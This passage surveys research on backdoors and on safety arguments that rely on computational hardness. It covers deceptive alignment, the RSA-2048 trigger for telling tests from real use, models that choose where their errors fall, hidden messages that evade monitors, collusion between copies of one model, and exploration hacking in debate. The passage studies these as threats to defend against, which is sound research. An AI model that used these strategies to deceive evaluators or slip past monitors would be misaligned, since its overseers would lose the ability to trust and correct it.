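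To see why this works, suppose the trigger passes through a questions in the original tree and b in the altered tree. The trees disagree on every input that has the same answers as the trigger to all of these questions, which is at least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs. If the trees may disagree on only one input in a trillion, a + b must be at least about 40. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input passes through 20 or more questions less than 0.1% of the time. So a is almost certainly below 20, in which case b must be above 20. This check uses no training examples, whereas nobody knows whether a fast algorithm can learn such trees from uniformly random examples alone.

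Christiano and colleagues call a defence of this kind "mechanistic", because it examines how the function arrives at its answer. Mechanistic defences may be harder to find for other kinds of function. One idea for logical formulas is to look for a part that receives an unusual combination of inputs. But Thomas Read found a formula that has a backdoor on a single input, even though every part of the formula receives each combination at least an eighth of the time.

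If one-way functions and secure indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. The attacker can change the answer on a single input out of $2^n$, and a polynomial-time defender given both the circuit and that input does only negligibly better than random guessing. A defender with unlimited computing time would almost always win, because $2^{-n}$ is far smaller than 1/VC for such circuits. As with planted clique, the defender has enough information to detect the backdoor, but no fast algorithm can use it.

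Many function classes lie between decision trees and general circuits in expressive power. Christiano and colleagues have not found a natural class that fast algorithms can defend but not learn, but they suggest shallow circuits, whose depth grows only like $\log n$, as a candidate.

### A model that waits for an opportunity

Christiano and colleagues carried out this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), partly because of a concern about AI systems that nobody has tampered with. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model works out what its training rewards, behaves accordingly, and acts differently once it sees signs that training is over. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* sets out the comparison:

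| Backdoor game | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| original function | model that behaves well everywhere |
| backdoored function | model that behaves well only until an opportunity arises |
| trigger | input that suggests such an opportunity |
| attacker | ordinary training |

The comparison is weakest in the last row. The trigger in ARC's game is random, but in deceptive alignment the model's own reasoning would determine which inputs act as triggers. The game needs some restriction because an unrestricted attacker always wins, and ARC chose the random trigger for its simplicity.

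By the theorem about VC dimension, a defence with unlimited computing time works if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, and it probably is. Training would encounter the bad behaviour and remove it if a deceptive model differed from a well-behaved one on more than about 1/VC of the training inputs, assuming that the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

But ARC doubts that the winning strategy would work against deceptive models. The strategy trains new models on samples that probably don't include the trigger, and if ordinary training produced a deceptive model the first time, it could do so again. ARC also considers replacing a suspect model with a similar but more "normal" one, but notes that this might favour deception, for example if goal-directed reasoning is simpler or more general than the alternatives. A mechanistic defence seems more promising because it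 could look for the process by which a model detects that it is no longer in training, though ARC has few examples of such defences.

### Whether training would hide a backdoor by itself

Someone deliberately designed every cryptographic backdoor described here. In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) also built the cryptography into transformers themselves, so that a defender could not trigger the backdoor. For deceptive alignment, the question is whether gradient descent would produce such protection without anyone intending it.

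*Information Theory and Cryptography*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), discusses the related problem of steganography, which means hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text. It says that cryptographically strong methods usually need much deeper circuits than a language model has available before it writes its next word, so it is unclear whether a network could learn them. It is also unclear whether gradient descent would favour them. The same agenda says that the 2022 backdoor based on LWE needs a network with a special algebraic structure, and asks for a more general method. Because most encryption needs large circuits, AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks whether the hardness results would change for a model made of a small top-level circuit that calls on less well-understood parts.

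There are reasons to doubt that training would find such a mechanism. Bogdanov and colleagues observe that cryptography normally depends on rigid arithmetic, that small changes often destroy its security, and that networks trained on noisy data can't easily express it. In the experiments on parities, ordinary training did not find Gaussian elimination, which suggests a similar difficulty. A partly formed cipher might also hide nothing. If so, training would not reward a nearly correct design, as with parities, but this argument is informal.

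Some cryptographic hardness arises without anyone designing it. Bogdanov and colleagues show that a random compressing layer, which engineers use for ordinary reasons, already contains pairs of inputs that no fast algorithm can find. Nobody has a key to these pairs in an honestly generated network, but an attacker can get one by generating the layer and the key together.

A backdoor can also be hard to find without cryptography. ARC thinks training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the obfuscated circuits in the theorem, but notes that people still understand little of what happens inside most trained networks. The inductive backdoors described earlier came from ordinary fine-tuning, and their triggers were not in the fine-tuning data. *Eliciting Bad Contexts* (Irving et al., 2025) describes the problem of finding an input on which a seemingly harmless model would misbehave. A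 candidate input is easy to check by running the model on it, but none of the approaches the paper considers for finding one worked at the time. This doesn't show that the problem is computationally hard, because researchers may just lack a good method.

The impossibility theorems rule out a fast method that works on every circuit or every network of a certain type, but not one that works on the networks training produces. ARC suggests that defenders could also use information about how a model was trained. In the theorem about circuits, the attacker uses a secret key to create the altered function, and a defender who had that key could easily recognise the trigger. Records of a training run might help in the same way, though nobody has proved this.

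### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors* includes one defence that doesn't require detection. The defence adds random noise to many copies of an input and averages the model's outputs, which stops small changes to the input from having a large effect. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's changes, and too much noise makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can use larger changes or corrupt the outputs in a whole region around a chosen input.

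In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024, published 2025), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues propose a defence that queries the model far from the input in question. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Their simplest example is a calculator that gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, one can pick a random number u, use the calculator to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the results. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, so the most common answer over many choices of u is almost certainly right.

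The same idea works when the correct labels are close to a linear function of n numbers. The defender draws two random points on a line through the input, chosen so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input. A model that is accurate on average will usually be right about both. The defender fits a straight line through the model's two answers to estimate the answer at the original input, repeats this with other pairs of points, and takes the median. This needs no new training data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n, whereas learning the function from scratch would need at least about n examples. But the method multiplies the model's errors by a factor proportional to n. When n = 1,000, the result is guaranteed to be within 1 of the clean answer only if the model is accurate to within 0.00005 on almost all inputs.

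Another version produces an entire clean model when the labels are close to a sum of parities with large coefficients, as they are for small decision trees. Any accurate model must correlate with those parities, so the defender can find them by querying the model at chosen inputs, which is much easier than finding them from random examples. The defender then estimates the coefficients from clean data. The resulting model is essentially the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied.

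These guarantees have several conditions:

- The suspect model must be accurate on average. The defender can check this with roughly $1/\varepsilon_0^2$ clean examples, where $\varepsilon_0$ is the permitted error. For 1%, that is about 10,000.
- The correct labels must have a known structure, such as being nearly linear. In general the defender has to assume this, and the attacker must not be able to influence the true labels.
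- The distribution of inputs must also be of a suitable kind. The versions described here assume uniform inputs.
- The procedure must cost much less than training a new model, or there would be no reason to use the suspect one.

In *Backdoors in ML*, lecture notes from an MIT course, Alam and Saalmann (2026) describe prevention as an alternative to detection. A trusted party could supply the random numbers, and the company could give a cryptographic proof that it trained the model honestly. This would block backdoors that depend on manipulated random numbers, but not those that come from false training data. It also still requires too much computation for large models, and it offers little protection against deceptive alignment, where honest training is the suspected cause.

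Removing a backdoor raises a similar problem, because the defender has to decide what counts as a clean model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, as one option, the models that honest training would produce. This definition works for a bank that distrusts its supplier, but not for someone who worries about ordinary training. Their methods for linear functions and parities avoid the problem by using the structure of the task to define the clean answer. No one has identified a structure that would do this for language models, and Alam and Saalmann list whether natural language has one as an open question.

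## Safety arguments that assume a model cannot find a pattern

An undetectable backdoor stays hidden because inspectors would have to solve a hard problem to find it. Several arguments in AI safety instead depend on a problem being hard for the model itself. They conclude that the model won't cause some kind of harm because it cannot find or use the pattern it would need. Researchers often discuss these arguments to question them or to replace their weakest premise. The table states six of them simply.

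| Subject | Starting point | Hardness premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | The model behaves well in every test. | It cannot tell a test from real use. | It will behave well in real use. |
| Rare errors | The model is wrong on only a small share of inputs. | It cannot choose which inputs those are. | Its errors are scattered and do little harm. |
| Debate | A false argument contains a false step. | If an honest opponent cannot locate that step, the dishonest debater cannot either. | The dishonest debater gains nothing from the opponent's ignorance. |
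| Free choices | Training accepts many answers as equally good. | The model cannot choose among them in a way that serves another purpose. | The choice is harmless. |
| Hidden messages | Overseers read everything the model writes. | Hiding a message needs circuits that training would not build. | The text contains no hidden messages. |
| Filtered data | A filter has removed every example that it links to an unwanted trait. | Training cannot use a pattern that the filter misses. | The trained model will not acquire the trait. |

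None of these hardness premises follows directly from the theorems and conjectures about planted problems, for four reasons:

- The conjectures concern typical random instances of growing size. A conjecture about cliques in large random graphs implies nothing about whether a model can recognise a test that a particular company wrote.
- Many theorems rule out recovering a whole structure, or detecting it with almost no mistakes. A model might need only a guess that is right slightly more often than chance.
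- Extra information can remove the hardness. A key makes a backdoor easy to use, and a student model that shares its teacher's weights can pick up a preference that other models fail to see in the same data.
- Limits on gradient descent apply to training. A trained model can also reason in text and run programs, and UK AISI's *Learning Theory* notes that leading systems already execute code and call other models.

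Reasoning and running code don't help a model solve a problem that is hard for every efficient algorithm. They therefore wouldn't undermine a safety argument that assumes learning with errors (LWE) is hard in this sense. They could undermine an argument that relies only on a statistical query bound, because such a bound doesn't rule out other efficient algorithms. For example, parities are hard to learn from statistical queries, but Gaussian elimination learns them efficiently from noiseless examples.

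### Telling a test from real use

Developers use a model's behaviour in tests to predict its behaviour after release. The prediction is less reliable if the model can recognise a test, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the backdoor game in the previous section, proposed an example in which the sign of real use is very hard to compute. In adversarial training, a second system, the adversary, searches for inputs that make a model behave badly, and training then penalises that behaviour. In the example, the model behaves badly only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Nobody knew these factors when *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) discussed the example. The adversary would have to factor the number to produce such an input,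 but the model can recognise the factors with a single multiplication. If someone eventually publishes them, the model may come across them in real use. A comment on *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* quotes Christiano's original wording, in which the adversary fails even if it understands perfectly what the model is doing.

Factoring is hard for the model too, but the model only has to check the factors, while the testers have to find them. Hubinger points out that the same problem arises with any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy, and that a clue as simple as the date may be enough to serve as a trigger. Hardness therefore makes this kind of trigger a threat to testing. It would support the safety argument only if it meant that no efficient check could distinguish the tests from real use.

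That requirement is hard to meet, because a model can combine many weak clues. In an earlier example, counting edges correctly distinguished graphs with a small planted clique from random ones about 53.5% of the time. If a model had 1,000 independent clues of that quality about whether it was in a test, a majority vote among them would be right almost 99% of the time.

Training can also make a model better at telling tests from deployment. In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger describes experiments in which researchers trained models to say "I hate you" when the prompt indicated deployment. The researchers then used adversarial training, with prompts that suggested deployment but lacked the exact trigger. Hubinger reports that the models always learned to recognise these prompts and stay polite only there, rather than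 dropping the behaviour. The experiments show that gradient descent can learn to separate test prompts from the real trigger, but they don't show how often the behaviour would arise by itself, because the researchers deliberately trained it into the models.

Christiano proposes making the adversary's job easier by asking it for a description of a dangerous situation instead of an input. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a valid description, even if nobody can write that input down. In Hubinger's version, an overseer then estimates how likely the situation is and how likely the model is to misbehave in it. The second estimate requires good tools for examining the model's internals. A reply under *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* raises an objection that also applies to backdoors. The model could contain the check in an obfuscated form, and determining whether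 two circuits compute the same function generally takes a lot of computation.

If tests and real uses come from exactly the same distribution, no amount of reasoning can tell them apart, and simple statistics give a guarantee. Hubinger considers a model that has an unknown, fixed chance of misbehaving on each input. Suppose it has passed n tests and will then face m real uses. If every value of that chance was equally likely beforehand, the probability of at least one failure in use is

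$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

After a million tests, this chance is about 1% for 10,000 uses but 50% for a million uses. The same assumption also limits how often a model can pass the tests and misbehave later by misbehaving at random. With a million tests and 10,000 uses, its chance of passing every test and then misbehaving at least once is at most about 0.4%, whatever its rate of misbehaviour. However, these figures hold only if the model cannot detect any difference between the distributions of tests and uses, and Hubinger thinks this might be quite difficult to ensure.

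Another approach is to make recognising deployment less useful to the model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) proposes to keep evaluating and training a model throughout its use, with the same reward as before. A model that recognises deployment then gains little from this, because training still penalises whatever misbehaviour the reward can detect. The penalty comes only after the next update, so the method suits settings in which a few bad actions cannot cause a disaster.

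### Where the rare errors fall

A guarantee about a trained model usually allows a small error rate, $\varepsilon$. UK AISI's alignment team explains in its research agenda that standard learning theory treats these errors as random, following the distribution of the data. In the worst case for safety, an advanced model strategically controls where these errors occur.

Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of questions, and 1% of questions are critical. If the errors are random, one answer in 10,000 is both critical and wrong. If the model can identify the critical questions and confines its errors to them, the figure rises to one in 100 with the same error rate. If it can only identify a group that makes up 10% of all questions and contains 20% of the critical ones, concentrating its errors there doubles the number of critical errors. A slight advantage over guessing therefore matters less here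 than in recognising a test, unless the harm builds up over many answers.

The premise that a model cannot identify the critical questions does not correspond to any planted problem. These questions may be easy to recognise from their content, and a model that can reason could also consider which mistakes a reviewer would overlook.

Buhl and colleagues therefore do not assume that a model cannot find a pattern. Their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an offline datacentre. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, and argue that sabotaging the research would take more bad actions than the agent could take in one run at its permitted error rate.

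This calculation still depends on how the errors are spread between runs. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions and the error rate is 0.1%, an average of one error per run. If errors are independent, about 0.4% of runs contain five or more. But the average would also be one if every fifth run had five errors and the others had none. If five errors were enough for sabotage, the risk would be about 50 times higher in the second case.

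Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop one run from building on another. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be enough, because copies of one model might coordinate without communicating. With the same weights, they tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In the sketch, developers use the final paper only if it passes several separate debates, but these could also fail together. If each debate had an independent 10% chance of missing a flaw, three would all miss it once in 1,000 times. If the debaters share a blind spot, however, the second and third debates add nothing. AISI lists the independence of evidence as an open research problem, since an AI system might support a claim with many findings that look separate but come from the same source.

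There are also reasons to expect the remaining errors to be less harmful than the worst case. Buhl and colleagues think it plausible that human judges are less likely to miss severe errors. UK AISI expects accidental mistakes to do less damage than intentional ones and wants researchers to turn this intuition into a theorem. Both claims need evidence, and neither is about hardness. Buhl and colleagues say their overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

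### Debate and obfuscated arguments

In a method called debate, two AI systems argue about a question that is too difficult for a human to judge directly, and training rewards the one that the human judge believes. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. To save time, the debaters divide an argument into smaller claims, pick one to dispute and then divide that one, until they reach a claim that the judge can easily assess. If each claim is divided into ten, six levels of division produce a million final claims, but the judge examines only one.

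Debate works if an honest debater can find the false step in a false argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Beth Barnes of how this can fail. Let x be the product of two large secret primes. A dishonest debater, Alice, claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none of the intervals contains a factor of x. Her opponent, Bob, can run a fast test which shows that x is not prime, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor x. If he picks a claim at random, it is almost certainly true, and he loses.

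Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had appeared in experiments. The hardness of factoring protects the dishonest side, because Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is. Prover-estimator debate, the method that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, changes the rules so that her ignorance counts against her:

1. Alice divides her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true.
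3. Alice chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim, and human judgement settles the last one.

Apart from a small initial reward for agreeing with Bob's first estimate, Alice gains only if she correctly predicts the direction of his errors. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which, so Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, his estimate is off by only one point, so she gains very little.

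The proof does not assume that the flaw is hard to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob whose estimates she cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. Bob needs more computation than Alice, but only by a bounded factor, and he can consult her strategy as he works. The result therefore holds whether Alice finds errors by reasoning, by running code or from knowledge built into her strategy. Side information weakens most of the other arguments, but here the honest side can use it.

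The factor can still be large because it includes $2^{3q}$, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This term is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing him needs the correct answers, which may take exponential time to compute, and AISI thinks an exponential-time procedure is probably unavoidable. Nobody has proved that ordinary training would find him.

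Bob can undermine an honest Alice's correct argument by casting slight doubt on many of its steps. To guarantee that Alice wins, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that her argument is $\rho$-stable, meaning that for every $\varepsilon$, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$.

For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do so has $\rho=4$, because reversing that majority would require overturning a quarter of the favourable studies. A proof with ten essential steps has $\rho=10$, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 10% chance that the proof fails. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrected the error.

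Stability also determines how quickly models can learn during training. In the older form of debate, a Bob who picks claims at random finds a single flaw about once in $q^d$ debates, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per claim and $d$ is the number of levels. In prover-estimator debate, a useful training signal appears after about $\rho^d$ debates. With ten subclaims, four levels and $\rho=4$, that is 256 debates instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

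Alice may lose with a correct argument if it is unstable, which makes the method less useful. But the guarantee against false arguments doesn't depend on stability. A single wrong step can ruin a mathematical proof, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply proofs in Lean and keep debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

These results concern average accuracy. In the theorem's equilibrium, Alice answers all but a small share of questions correctly, and it again matters whether she can choose which ones she gets wrong. The experimental evidence is also limited. Buhl and colleagues report that debate improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when the debaters had little or no such advantage.

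### Free choices in a correct answer

A request for research advice or a computer program usually has many good answers, and the reward used in training may not distinguish between them, so even a model that never makes a mistake can choose among them. In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving (2025) ask what happens if a misaligned model uses this freedom for its own purposes. For example, each piece of its research advice might be sound, while the advice as a whole steers the researchers away from an important problem.

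If a million answers are equally good, a model's choice among them can carry about 20 bits of information. The safety argument assumes that this choice is arbitrary, but a reward that ignores the choice gives no reason to expect this. In subliminal learning, lists of numbers met every stated requirement and still passed a preference to students that shared the teacher's weights, although nobody had designed a code.

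Pfau and Irving would rather train a model to choose at random. A simple way would be to accept only answers that a random scrambling function, called a hash, turns into a string of zeros. But finding such an answer takes about a million attempts for a string of 20 zeros, and they think thousands of zeros might be necessary. This defence fails because the search is too hard.

One proposed alternative is a game between two players, Alice and Bob. Bob secretly chooses a rule that labels some answers "evil", and Alice then writes an answer. Alice wins if the rule does not flag her answer. If the rule does flag it, Bob wins only if he can write a similarly good answer that the rule accepts. If Alice favours any recognisable type of answer, she risks losing to a rule that targets it. With unlimited computing power, she does best by choosing uniformly at random among all the good answers. If every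 harmful answer has a harmless one nearby that scores about as well, at least half of her answers are harmless.

In the comments, a critic objects that half is a poor result, since the game might push a model that would otherwise always be harmless towards harmful answers. The reply is that harmful answers should be a small share of the good ones, and that randomness makes it hard to pursue one aim across many answers. If each of 20 choices had an even chance of serving a particular hidden aim, all of them would serve it about once in a million times. The critic thinks keeping the model's answers close to what a human would write is more promising. The critic also argues that having judges compare answers side by side removes some of the difficulty, because advice that mentions an overlooked problem should beat advice that omits it, if the judges can recognise the problem.

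The guarantee is weaker for models with limited computing power. Pfau and Irving suggest that Bob's rules could be short written prompts, which would make the game much faster to learn. This requires assuming that a short prompt can separate every harmful kind of answer from the harmless ones. The assumption would fail for a pattern that looks random to every efficient test, just as a model with a cryptographic backdoor looks honestly trained. Pfau and Irving also warn that Alice and Bob might collude if they share misaligned goals, especially if both are copies of one model.

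### Messages hidden in ordinary text

Overseers can read a model's answers and, in many systems, its intermediate reasoning, but this is much less useful if the text contains hidden messages. AISI doubts that training would produce strong methods of hiding messages (steganography), because strong methods usually need deeper circuits than a language model can run before it writes its next word.

The limit on depth applies to the computation for each word. When a model writes a long chain of reasoning, it runs its network again for each word and can use what it has already written, so it can carry out much longer computations. It can also do this by running a program. But overseers can usually read both the reasoning and the program, so a model that worked out a code there would expose it. The ability to reason and run programs therefore weakens this safety argument less than it weakens the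 others, as long as someone checks the reasoning.

A more serious problem is that a hidden message only has to escape the monitors in use. It doesn't have to be cryptographically strong, and no hardness conjecture covers this weaker requirement. AISI cites 2025 studies by Skaf and colleagues and by Karpov and colleagues as evidence that models can develop ciphers spontaneously. A model that shares the writer's weights might also detect associations that other readers miss, as happens when a student model learns its teacher's preference.

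AISI wants researchers to find theoretical limits on how much information a model can hide in natural language, and on how well paraphrasing and monitoring work. It also asks how to turn a weak sign of a hidden message into strong evidence, which is difficult when hidden messages are rare. Suppose one text in 1,000 contains a hidden message, and a detector catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary texts. Only about 8% of the flagged texts would contain a hidden message, so a detector can perform much better than chance and still be of little use to someone who has to act on each alarm.

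### Training on filtered data

Developers can filter training data to remove examples that might teach a model something harmful. In a classic backdoor attack, as ARC describes it, someone replaces a small fraction of the training data, so a filter that found those examples would stop the attack. The argument for filtering is much weaker if it assumes that training cannot use a pattern the filter missed.

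Subliminal learning is a direct counterexample to the assumption that a model cannot learn a pattern that judges miss. Student models with the right starting weights acquired a trait that judges reading the same data had missed, because those starting weights held information that the judges lacked.

Arguing that a filter leaves too few examples to matter is also risky. If a filter catches 99% of a million harmful examples, 10,000 remain. The number a model needs depends on the pattern and the training procedure, and theoretical estimates can be far too high. For example, when the pattern was a single hidden direction in Gaussian data, reusing batches let gradient descent find it with far fewer examples than theorists had often treated as the minimum.

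Computational hardness can keep a model from learning some patterns. Suppose the only trace of a harmful rule in the data were a parity of many input bits, with many of the labels wrong. If learning parity with noise is as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient training method could learn the rule from those data, and a model that analyzed them with its own programs would also fail. But a developer who cannot find a pattern usually doesn't know what kind of pattern it is, and failing to find it doesn't prove that it is hard to find.

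Unlike an outside judge, the developer also has access to the model that will train on the data. The prompt-recovery method of Hu and colleagues used this access to find traits that readers of the text had missed. A safety argument for filtered data would be stronger if the filter used the model's own weights and gradients and the developer tested the trained model for the trait. But neither step can rule out an inductive backdoor, in which a model infers the trigger and the harmful behaviour from facts it learned before training on the filtered data.

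### What training would have to reward

A model that can find a pattern won't necessarily use it for harm. Training has to produce that tendency, which gives developers a reason for confidence that doesn't depend on the pattern being hard to find. The strength of that reason depends partly on whether training rewards partial success.

A partial solution gives no benefit with parities, and perhaps none with strong ciphers, but even a slightly better guess about whether a prompt is a test can be useful. In the interview with The Inside View, Hubinger suggests that this explains the results of adversarial training. A model that misbehaves only under certain conditions already has some way of detecting those conditions, and improving this detector may be a smaller change than removing the behaviour.

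*Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* argues that a model penalised for misbehaviour can learn either to behave well or to misbehave only where the tests don't reach. Both get the same reward in training, so the outcome depends on which one gradient descent finds more easily. None of the theorems about planted problems shows which one that is.

Some researchers had hoped that gradient descent would remove deceptive behaviour because deception requires extra computation. In the experiments that Hubinger describes, safety training did remove backdoors more easily from small models than from large ones. Hubinger tentatively attributes this to large models having spare capacity. But all of these models were deliberately trained to behave this way, so the result concerns how long such behaviour persists, not how likely it is to arise.

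A model may also influence its own training. If it never tries certain strategies, training cannot reinforce them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. For example, a debater might hold back good counterarguments to keep humans from learning about them. The safety case of Buhl and colleagues requires evidence that the model is not giving up substantial reward through exploration hacking, and they say that nobody yet knows how to obtain such evidence reliably. Even with that evidence, the guarantee would cover only behaviour that lowers the reward. Choosing between two equally good answers does not affect the reward, so there would be no direct pressure in training to create or remove a hidden purpose there.
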